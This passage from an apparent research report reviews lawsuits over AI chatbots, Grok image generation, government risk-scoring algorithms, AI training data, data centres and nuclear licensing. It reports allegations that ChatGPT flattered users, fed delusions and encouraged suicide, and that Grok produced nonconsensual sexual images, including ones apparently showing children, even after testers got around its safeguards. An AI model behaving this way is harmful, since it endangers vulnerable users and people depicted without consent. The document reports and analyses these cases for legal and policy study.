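Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot Setzer used was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. The company can lift its ban on chat for teenagers at any time, unless the settlement's private terms forbid it.

### ChatGPT's parental controls

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, four months after his death. The same day, OpenAI published a post that referred to recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises and promised parental controls soon. It released the controls on September 29. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as memory and voice, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of possible self-harm. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it, though OpenAI then tells the parent. In January 2026, the company began estimating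 users' ages from their behaviour to restrict the accounts of likely minors.

The timing suggests more strongly than in Character.AI's case that the lawsuit prompted the change. OpenAI had already promised parental controls when the FTC opened its inquiry on September 11, though the inquiry may have hurried the company. A letter from 44 attorneys general urging AI companies to protect children came only one day before the suit. OpenAI may have been planning the controls anyway, since many other online services have them, but the family's complaint is the best explanation for why it announced them that day.

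No judge had ruled by then, so publicity probably did more than the legal threat. Newspapers around the world quoted the complaint's long extracts from Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. A family that gave an interview without suing might have had some of the same effect.

The parents had also requested independent audits and an automatic cut-off for conversations about self-harm methods, but OpenAI's new measures included neither. Without audits, outsiders cannot easily check how well the other safeguards work. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

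### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Some plaintiffs had lost relatives to suicide, and others alleged that ChatGPT had driven them into delusions. Their lawyers came from the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had also worked together on Garcia's case. The lawyers blamed ChatGPT features such as a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to flatter.

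In *Order Re* (Superior Court of California, February 3, 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431, which puts one judge in charge of the shared evidence and legal questions. Coordination can help plaintiffs divide the cost of searching what they expect to be terabytes of company data. But OpenAI supported the request, while Adam Raine's father and a bank that had filed another of the suits opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until the new judge took over, so the Raines had to wait even though they had sued first.

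Murphy did not decide whether ChatGPT is defective, and in May 2026 National Law Review described the main legal questions as unsettled. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is "a software-based service". Conway rejected that argument in Florida, but a California judge accepted a similar one about Facebook in 2023. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from lawsuits over content that other people post. This law is hard to apply to chatbots because the company's own model writes the replies.

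The plaintiffs may also need to show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult when developers cannot explain why a model produced one sentence rather than another. National Law Review illustrates this problem with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI's newer safeguards may help the plaintiffs show feasibility, because the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that juries in strict liability cases may hear about safety improvements a manufacturer made after an accident. In theory this rule could discourage companies from making such improvements, but OpenAI added parental controls while the Raines were suing it in California.

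*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the proceeding was still growing in October 2026, when Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco that they expected to be added to it.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Each filed in their own state's courts, but they share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Including Florida's earlier case, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims.

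The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds, particularly when addressing parents. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged or assisted suicide and violence, fed delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The states had already alleged that users can easily get around some of the guardrails.

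Civil penalties for deception can reach $10,000 per wilful violation in Arizona and $40,000 per violation in Iowa, so the total could be large for a product with so many users. An injunction against false claims wouldn't necessarily make ChatGPT safer, since OpenAI could comply by promising less. The allegations about children could force more practical changes, because the states say OpenAI fails to properly check whether its users are minors.

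Iowa's complaint also has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count concerns how OpenAI develops new models more directly than anything in the family cases does. The other complaints cite the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face. As of early December, the states' suits were less than two months old. OpenAI had introduced parental controls a year before the states sued, so the suits did not prompt those controls.

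### Grok and the Dutch injunction

At the end of December 2025, Musk announced that users of X, his social network, could ask Grok to edit pictures posted there. Many used it to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users after widespread condemnation, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Five days later, X announced that it would stop Grok from showing real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal. Matthews (2026) reports that journalists at The Verge could still make such images the next day. Quartz reports that Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation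 and the European Commission had ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. xAI later told a Dutch court that it had strengthened its safeguards again on January 20.

The Dutch group Offlimits, which combats online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were too slow, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). Offlimits wrote to the companies behind X and Grok on February 4 and received no answer. On February 19 it applied to the Amsterdam District Court for summary proceedings, the Dutch counterpart of a request for a preliminary injunction. Judge E.A. Messer ruled in its favour on March 26.

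The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims, so the dispute was over whether their safeguards worked. In early March their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok could still make sexual images of real people without their consent. On March 9 Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The companies also weakened their case by arguing that no safeguard could be 100% effective. Messer found in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) that the companies had not shown their measures to be effective, while Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt.

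Dutch law made this case much easier to bring than American law would have. A foundation can sue to protect other people's interests if doing so is part of its stated purpose, and Offlimits did not have to name its supporters or prove how many people it represented. Its claims about pictures of real people relied on the EU's data protection law, which gives individuals rights over images of themselves. Its claims about child abuse material, which may show a person who does not exist, relied on the general Dutch law of wrongful acts.

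xAI argued that its users create the images and Grok is only their tool. Messer answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whoever is liable for them. The company has not abandoned the point. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

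The injunction forbids xAI to make or distribute sexual images in which people living in the Netherlands are undressed without their explicit consent. It also forbids the company to produce or offer child sexual abuse material there. X's American and Irish companies may not offer Grok on the social network while it breaks the bans that apply to them. All three defendants must explain in writing how they have complied, and each faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it fails to comply, up to €10 million.

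A defendant would reach that cap after 100 days, and the three together could owe at most €30 million. Companies of this size can afford that, and Offlimits would then have to return to court to increase the pressure.

The order protects only people living in the Netherlands, and Messer declined to rule on images of fictional people distributed in other countries. Offlimits (2026) maintains that the order applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives and so cannot protect Dutch residents without dropping the feature everywhere. That is a reasonable account of how xAI would have to comply, but it does not extend the order's protection to people living elsewhere.

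It is unclear whether xAI complied. As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have announced a compliance letter, a penalty payment or an appeal. xAI may have fixed Grok, or Offlimits may not have published any later tests. Jahangir calls the ruling the first binding injunction in Europe against an AI image generator over such content. It is the clearest injunction that a civil society group has won against a generative AI product, but the legal victory is much better documented than any later change in Grok.

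The European Parliament voted 569 to 45 to ban these tools earlier on the day of the ruling, so the ruling did not produce the EU's new law, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). The ban took effect in early December and covers every company that offers such a tool in the EU, whereas the injunction binds only xAI and X. Minnesota also has a ban, which remained in force in September 2026 despite a challenge by xAI, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026).

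The court acted much faster than the European Commission, which opened an investigation of X in January and had still not finished it on December 3, as Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service each year. X's three reports did not mention Grok as a risk, and one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Offlimits got further by running its own tests of Grok and showing a judge the results.

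Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, also sued xAI, in London in June 2026, over sexualised images of her. In July she asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against them, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). Her claim relies on privacy and data protection law, as Offlimits' did for images of real people, but covers only herself. A proposed class action in California alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create child sexual abuse material and then trains the model on it, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiffs proved that, they could ask for changes to the training data as well as to the filters.

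### Effects on model releases

None of these suits appears to have delayed the general release of a model. Character.AI removed one kind of chat for minors, OpenAI added controls and began estimating users' ages, and xAI restricted image editing. The Dutch injunction could force the companies to remove Grok from X, but only until they fix the fault.

GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT at issue in many of the complaints, is the closest example of a whole model being withdrawn. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, ten days after Murphy's order, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. OpenAI had first removed the model in August 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued, but restored it within days because paying users complained. The company therefore already wanted to replace GPT-4o before the first of these cases began, though the lawsuits may have made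 it less willing to give in to users the second time.

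## What lawsuits have changed in government algorithms, training data and data centres

In most of the chatbot suits, plaintiffs ask courts to apply general duties of care to a new kind of product. Government agencies, companies that train on personal data and builders of data centres already have more specific duties under privacy, equality, pollution and planning law. Plaintiffs can enforce these duties without convincing a judge that AI is dangerous. Campaigners have ended several government systems by suing under these laws, though agencies have sometimes continued much the same practices by other means.

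### SyRI and its successors

SyRI, the Dutch welfare fraud system, linked files from several public bodies. A group of these bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, would ask the social affairs minister to run the system. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing and fines. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, and anyone above a preset cut-off became a potential hit. Officials removed what they thought were false positives. The minister then sent the agencies a "risk report" on each remaining person, and the law did not require anyone to tell that person.

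A coalition of civil liberties groups sued the state in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The court refused to hear the claims of two individuals in the coalition but let privacy groups proceed. An American federal court would probably have done nearly the opposite.

The groups relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a government to interfere with private life if the interference has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges first considered how serious the interference was. They found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed, because several agencies could use the report for months and the police could ask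 for it.

The judges did not decide whether the law was clear enough. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, since the state estimated welfare fraud alone at between half a billion and one billion euros. They also rejected the groups' argument that the state had to show in advance that SyRI worked.

SyRI failed in court because the law behind it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting people's privacy. The state kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour to it. It described the model as a simple decision tree but gave the judges no means of checking. People could hardly contest a risk report without knowing which warning signs the model used. The state had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and nobody outside the government could tell whether the model singled out poor people or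 immigrants. No independent body checked before each project whether the agencies needed so much data.

On February 5, 2020, the court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding force. The government did not appeal, according to IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, so the case ended the system in less than two years. But the judges did not forbid risk profiling in general, and they upheld a separate section of the same law that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud.

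The Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems because of the judgment, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*. The tax service also stopped using one, although the data protection authority was already investigating it. A year later, at least 25 municipalities were profiling residents with algorithms, NL Times reported in *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021). Not all of them were looking for fraud; Breda, for example, used algorithms to decide what kinds of homes to build.

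In 2022 Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* described a practice much closer to SyRI. Government documents showed that agencies had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods and combined data on residents' debts, cars, relationships and water use. The warning signs included having a baby while single and on welfare. Legal experts told the journalists that the government had kept using a slightly adapted SyRI. Some of these experts came from the coalition that had sued, so they were not neutral, but the documents are good evidence that the data sharing continued. The section that the court upheld probably made this easier. The social affairs minister, Carola Schouten, announced an external review, but Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024) reports that local investigations were still finding such profiling in early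 2024.

### The British visa tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green. The tool gave higher risk scores to applicants with "suspect" nationalities. Officials examined their applications more sceptically, took longer over them and were much more likely to refuse them, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, an account from the claimants' barristers.

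In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful and suspend it. Foxglove, a nonprofit that brings cases about technology, supported the claim. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), they argued that the tool's discrimination breached the Equality Act 2010 and that the tool was irrational, a ground on which English judges can overturn an official decision.

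On August 3, before any hearing, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. The Home Office switched the tool off four days later and set a deadline of October 30 for the redesign. In the meantime, officials were to sort applications by personal details such as previous travel, but not nationality.

Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) quotes the Home Office as saying that it did not accept the allegations and had already been reviewing the tool. That may be true, but the lawsuit best explains why the Home Office stopped using the tool that week, since its lawyers announced the decision in a letter replying to the claim. The Home Office also avoided a ruling on whether it could score people by nationality by withdrawing the tool early, so the claimants had no precedent to use against later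 tools.

### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho decides how much Medicaid money to spend on home care for adults with developmental disabilities. Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2012, more than a dozen people brought class actions after the state cut individual budgets by more than half, Courthouse News reported. The state refused to disclose its budget formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, ACLU of Idaho lawyers obtained an injunction that stopped the cuts and made the state publish the formula. An appeals court upheld the order in 2015.

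A federal judge struck down the formula in March 2016. The plaintiffs relied on the constitutional right to due process, which bars a state from taking away a benefit arbitrarily or without a fair chance to object. In a settlement the judge approved in January 2017, Idaho agreed to build a constitutionally adequate replacement, and the court kept the power to enforce the agreement, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025).

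The judge had thought this might take two years. Idaho promised to finish by 2020 but missed both that date and the court's final deadline of 2022, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outsider who helps the two sides reach decisions and reports to the judge. Secrecy had become a problem again because the state considered buying an assessment tool whose publisher forbids Medicaid recipients to read the manual. The ACLU of Idaho reported that a magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from them even during an appeal "defies logic".

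Idaho's Medicaid programme was still publishing updates on its assessment tool in September 2025. While the work continues, participants keep the highest budget they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs have therefore benefited from the delay. The court could freeze the budgets with one order, but it has spent years trying to get a better formula, which is consistent with Lon Fuller's doubts about judges managing complicated problems.

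### The French risk score

Cnaf, France's national family benefits agency, calculates more than 13 million risk scores a month from data on 32 million people. A low income, unemployment or disability benefits can raise a household's score, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. The group and 14 other organisations challenged the system in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more had joined by January 2026.

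One of their claims concerns Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Cnaf maintains that staff decide whom to check. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants argue that the score is itself the decision, relying on a 2023 ruling by the EU's top court about credit scores. They also quote minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, which record that staff check almost every file in the top 1%. This supports their argument well, because staff who nearly always follow a ranking add little judgment.

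The claimants also allege discrimination. Cnaf replies that it needs household income and family details to calculate benefits, and that random checks would merely put more pressure on other people. But using a fact to calculate someone's benefit is different from using it to decide whom to investigate. La Quadrature says that France's rights ombudsman confirmed serious discrimination. In their reply brief, published online by the social workers' association ANAS, the claimants quote a more cautious finding, that the agency had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination.

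Cnaf introduced a new model in January 2026 and, for the first time, published the source code of the version in use. The model leaves out nationality, gender, address and past checks, according to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). The model still uses income and the amounts of several benefits. The claimants say that an internal Cnaf study found the same groups over-represented among the highest scores in both the old and new models.

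Cnaf needed a new model anyway because it had started pre-filling claimants' income declarations in 2025. Minutes of a November 2025 Cnaf ethics meeting suggest the case influenced the design, since they mention a high risk of litigation over such models across Europe. The lawsuit probably made the agency more open and more careful about sensitive data, but did not cause it to replace the model.

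The two sides describe the system's importance very differently. Cnaf says the algorithm selects fewer than 1% of all checks, but most checks are automatic comparisons of data. Of the 2.5 million checks that staff carried out in 2024, the algorithm selected 6.5%, or about 160,000. The claimants put that number at roughly 254,000 in 2021, so it had already fallen considerably by the time they sued.

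La Quadrature expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there was no public sign of a ruling by early December. In November the group opened another case, this one over the several thousand benefit checks that police request each year, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026).

### Training data

Privacy law has done less to stop companies from training models. In April 2025 Meta told its European users that from May 27 it would train AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied for a preliminary injunction, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on May 23.

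Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate interest, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. The judges accepted that training AI was a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would work as well. In weighing the interests, they stressed that the posts were already public, that Meta removed identifiers such as email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private. They also rejected a claim under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how large platforms combine data from different services, because Meta was not matching individual users' records.

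The Hague judges had also weighed privacy against a legitimate aim, but the Dutch state had kept its model secret and had not told people when it flagged them, whereas Meta had announced its plan and let people opt out. A post in a training set is also much less likely than a risk report to lead to an inspection of someone's home. The Cologne ruling was only a provisional assessment, but the association could not appeal, and the training was due to start four days later. When SOMI, a Dutch foundation, asked another German court for a similar order that summer, it lost because it had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent.

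Complaints to regulators had delayed Meta for longer. Meta first planned to start this training in June 2024, but postponed it for eleven months at the Irish regulator's request after noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to 11 European data protection authorities. In May 2025 noyb threatened Meta with an injunction and a collective claim for damages. That August it published a survey in which only 7% of German users wanted Meta to train on their data, but public opinion doesn't settle whether Meta has a legitimate interest.

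A few legal actions have stopped training on particular data or forced a company to delete data or algorithms. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator took X to court, and X agreed to stop training Grok on posts it had collected from European users over about three months. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers settled a US government case by agreeing to delete algorithms built with data collected from children without their parents' consent. Anthropic's copyright settlement required it to destroy pirated book files, but not its models. In November 2025 a Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing the lyrics of nine German songs in its models, a decision open to appeal. A developer could comply with any of these terms and still train larger models.

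### Turbines and planning permission

Data centres are easier targets because they need permits. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, told xAI that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. That law lets private groups enforce pollution rules after giving 60 days' notice. The NAACP alleged that xAI had installed as many as 35 gas turbines, with a capacity of about 420 megawatts, at its Colossus data centre in Memphis without the required permits. Supporters of the project said the turbines were temporary and exempt.

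About two weeks later, the county health department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 megawatts. The company had applied in January, so the threatened lawsuit did not prompt the application. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the following week, which suggests that the dispute had not delayed the model's training.

In April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI over another group of turbines, in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, joined the Southern Environmental Law Center in representing the NAACP. The complaint alleges that xAI ran 27 turbines without a permit. If the NAACP proves this, a judge can impose penalties and order xAI to switch them off. But xAI could then get a permit, fit better pollution controls or buy electricity from the grid. Any of these might mean cleaner air for people living nearby, but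 AI development would slow only until the power came back.

Lawsuits over planning decisions can stop a data centre before it is built. In December 2023 Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned about 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield for the Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not advertised the public hearing properly. The developers appealed. The county could also advertise a new hearing properly and vote again, so the ruling may not stop the project.

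In July 2025, British ministers approved a 90-megawatt data centre at Iver, west of London, without requiring an environmental impact assessment. Foxglove and the environmental charity Global Action Plan challenged the approval, and in January 2026 the government conceded that it had made a legal error and that the permission should not stand. Foxglove won this concession before a judge had ruled, as it had with the visa tool. Ministers could still approve the project after a proper assessment, and a company that needs the computing power sooner can rent it elsewhere.

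### How often these suits succeed

SyRI, the visa tool and Idaho's formula all ended after lawsuits, while the consumer association in Cologne lost its case. There are good reasons why governments might be much easier to beat in court than AI companies. A government has to justify interfering with people's rights, its secrecy counts against it, and someone whose benefit it has cut has an obvious injury.

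But these cases overrepresent successful lawsuits, because campaigners publicise their victories, journalists write about systems that a court has struck down, and groups with small budgets choose the cases they are most likely to win. An agency that wins a case over its software attracts little attention outside its own country. On the other hand, the cases may understate the effect of litigation, because they omit any systems that officials abandoned for fear of a lawsuit.

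The result also depends on what counts as success. All three government systems ended, but Dutch agencies continued similar profiling, Idaho had no new formula years later, and Britain redesigned its visa process without a court ruling on the use of nationality. A better estimate would start from a list compiled without regard to outcome, such as the Dutch government's public register of algorithms. Researchers could count how many of those systems faced a legal challenge and how many challenges ended the system, then check what the agency was using two years later.

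## Nuclear power: whether delay won in court made plants safer

Nuclear reactors, like data centres, need permits, and American opponents of nuclear power have challenged those permits for more than fifty years, winning several long delays. It is harder to tell whether the delays made anyone safer, because over the same period regulators rewrote their rules, interest rates rose sharply, growth in electricity demand slowed and a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

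### Calvert Cliffs and Vermont Yankee

Until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed the plants. The AEC took a narrow view of NEPA, which came into force in January 1970. It put off its first NEPA reviews for 14 months, planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, and considered environmental objections at a licensing hearing only if somebody raised them. According to the NRC's official history, the AEC feared delays and thought nuclear plants were cleaner than coal anyway.

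Environmental groups sued the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, and won. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971) that the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" while others argued. It had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harms. The ruling affected 97 reactors, about a third of them already under construction, according to Resources for the Future, a research institute.

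The AEC still licensed some nuclear plants after the ruling, so Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* exaggerates in stating that the agency halted all licensing for 18 months. In *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, the policy scholar Linda Cohen studied 116 reactors and counted nine construction permits and six operating licences among them in 1972. The AEC let work continue at Calvert Cliffs because stopping would have been very expensive, and Congress allowed temporary operating licences without a NEPA review for about a year.

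Licensing did slow down, though. Utilities that applied for a construction permit in 1967 waited 13 months on average, and those that applied in 1970 waited 38. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* estimates that the ruling added about two years to construction time. But the AEC was struggling before the judges ruled. Between 1965 and 1970, its caseload grew by about 600% and its regulatory staff by only 50%. Once the AEC had adjusted to the new reviews, the average wait fell to 24 months for utilities that applied in 1972.

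In 1976 the same court ruled against the NRC over two more plants, Vermont Yankee and Midland. In the Vermont Yankee case, it faulted the hearing at which the agency had considered nuclear waste, partly because opponents could not cross-examine the agency's experts. The NRC stopped issuing permits and licences for three months. The pause delayed a plant at Hartsville, Tennessee, that no private group had opposed. Government auditors also found delays at Hartsville unrelated to the courts. For example, the agency took 33 days to get a short notice published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

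In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed both decisions. It held unanimously that judges may not impose more procedures on an agency than the law requires, and condemned "judicial intervention run riot", as Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) recounts. The three-month halt had therefore rested largely on a mistake of law. Judges could still overturn a decision that broke a statute or lacked a reasoned explanation, so NEPA cases continued.

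### The two-year halt over nuclear waste

In June 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck down an NRC rule about storing used fuel after a reactor closes. The agency had assumed that the country would eventually build a permanent repository. Several states and environmental groups argued that it also had to consider what would happen if nobody built one, and the judges agreed. They also ordered a closer study of leaks and fires at the pools that hold used fuel. In August 2012 the NRC stopped making final decisions on new reactors and licence renewals. It resumed in October 2014, according to *Commercial Nuclear Reactor Licensing Hurdles* (2015).

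The halt was limited. The agency kept working on applications and withheld only the final decision, Common Dreams (2012) reported. A reactor whose owner had applied for renewal early enough could keep running after its old licence expired. The groups behind the case said that rising costs and cheaper alternatives had already "essentially sidetracked" most new reactor projects, according to Power Magazine.

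The two-year halt led to a better study, but it is hard to identify anyone it made safer. The study covers storing used fuel for 60 years, for another 100 years and indefinitely, and the NRC can now apply it to every plant (NRC, 2014). The agency did not order any utility to change how it stored fuel. In a separate decision in May 2014, it declined to make utilities move fuel from crowded pools into dry containers sooner. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which had helped bring the case, thought the new rule still left long-term health risks (*Nuclear Waste Storage Decision Poses Long-Term Public Health Risks*). A second challenge failed in 2016.

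### Injunctions in Japan

Japanese judges have gone further than American ones and ordered reactors to stay off. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant to melt down. The country's other reactors then closed one by one for inspections. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, issued stricter rules in July 2013. Residents who did not trust those rules asked judges to block restarts.

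| Reactors | Order | Overturned or lifted | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohi 3 and 4 | Fukui District Court, May 2014 | Nagoya High Court, July 2018 | None |
| Takahama 3 and 4 | Fukui District Court, April 2015 | Same court, December 2015 | 8 months |
| Takahama 3 and 4 | Otsu District Court, March 2016 | Osaka High Court, March 2017 | 12 months |
| Ikata 3 | Hiroshima High Court, December 2017 | Same court, September 2018 | 9 months |
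| Ikata 3 | Hiroshima High Court, January 2020 | Same court, March 2021 | 14 months |

In the Ohi case, Judge Hideaki Higuchi pointed out that earthquakes had exceeded the design assumptions of Japanese nuclear plants five times in less than ten years. But he gave an ordinary judgment, which had no force while the plant's operator, Kansai Electric, appealed. Kansai Electric restarted both reactors in spring 2018, before the appeal judges ruled.

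The other plaintiffs asked for provisional injunctions, which take effect immediately. The Otsu order was the first to shut down a running reactor. The judge thought Kansai Electric had not adequately explained why the plant was safe, but the appeal judges in Osaka found the regulator's standards reasonable. At Ikata, judges first feared that an eruption of Mount Aso, about 130 kilometres away, could reach the plant. Different judges of the same court later decided that nobody had shown a sufficient risk of such an eruption while the reactor was in use. In both places the result depended on how much the judges trusted the regulator.

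The injunctions banned operation without requiring the companies to fix anything, and the companies could restart the reactors once other judges lifted the bans. The main safety improvements came from the 2013 rules, which applied whether or not anybody sued. At Ohi, for example, Kansai Electric had to prepare for ground shaking about a fifth stronger than it had assumed.

### What delay cost

Supporters of nuclear power have often blamed its opponents for the rise in American construction costs. Opponents could become "intervenors", full parties to a plant's licensing hearing, and could go to court if they lost. Cohen's study is the best evidence from the period. She used a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences, to see which objections were associated with longer waits for a construction permit.

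Objections about emergency safety were associated with 11 extra months of delay, quality assurance objections with 7, and NEPA objections with 6. Procedural complaints, such as claims that the hearing board was biased, were not associated with any extra delay. Cohen concluded that the agency's own uncertainty about safety caused most of the delay and that legal manoeuvres caused little. Her method can't fully separate the effect of the objections from that of the plants themselves, because a plant with a doubtful design might have attracted more objections and also needed a longer review.

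Estimates from the late 1970s put the cost of a month's delay at between a third and two-thirds of 1% of a plant's construction cost. At those rates, 11 months would have added roughly 4% to 7%. Cohen estimated in her 1979 thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, that some delays raised costs by up to 10%. These are large sums, but small compared with the total increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) cites a survey in which plants begun after 1970 exceeded their cost estimates by an average of 241%, before interest.

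Delay became more expensive after Cohen finished her study. By 1981 interest rates had reached 15% to 20%, and a day's delay could cost half a million dollars, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981). Her figures therefore probably understate what a long fight cost in the 1980s. But the same article lists construction problems, supply shortages and slow bureaucracy among the central causes of delay, and says bills to restrict intervenors failed partly because they did not address these problems.

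Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute 72% of the increase in the cost of a standard American reactor design between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Workers also installed less steel and concrete per hour, with a sharp drop after Three Mile Island. In one set of interviews, workers said they could not work productively for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or the work area was overcrowded.

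The researchers then looked more closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attribute about 30% of the rise in its cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. This is a rough estimate for a structure that makes up only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, and the study does not measure lawsuits. Lawsuits or interventions may have led to some of the regulation behind that 30%, so litigation's true share may not be zero. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that also has no category for lawsuits by opponents. It attributes cost overruns to suppliers, builders, designers, lenders and the regulator.

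Two recent projects went badly even though they avoided the delay that opponents had won in court. Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina got their licences early in 2012, a few months before the halt over waste. VC Summer's owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion, and by 2020 Vogtle's estimated cost had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion.

Weak demand for electricity also delayed or ended reactor projects. In the early 1970s the Environmental Defense Fund argued that the AEC should consider whether energy conservation could replace the planned Nine Mile Point 2 reactor in New York. The agency eventually considered the argument but approved the plant. Shortly afterwards, the utility postponed construction by a year because demand had unexpectedly fallen. Many American utilities later canceled reactors they no longer needed, so a lawsuit against one of those reactors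 could look much more effective than it was.

### What opponents won for safety

Intervenors rarely changed the plants they opposed. Cohen's table of outcomes includes 56 disputes about safety, covering radiation in normal operation, accidents and quality assurance. In 52 of them, licensing boards rejected the objection, sent it elsewhere or ruled that it was outside the case. The other four led only to extra monitoring or tests. Boards refused to consider any of the 18 objections about accidents, usually because these challenged the agency's general rules rather than a particular plant. Environmental objections did somewhat better, leading to major concessions in 2 of 22 technical disputes.

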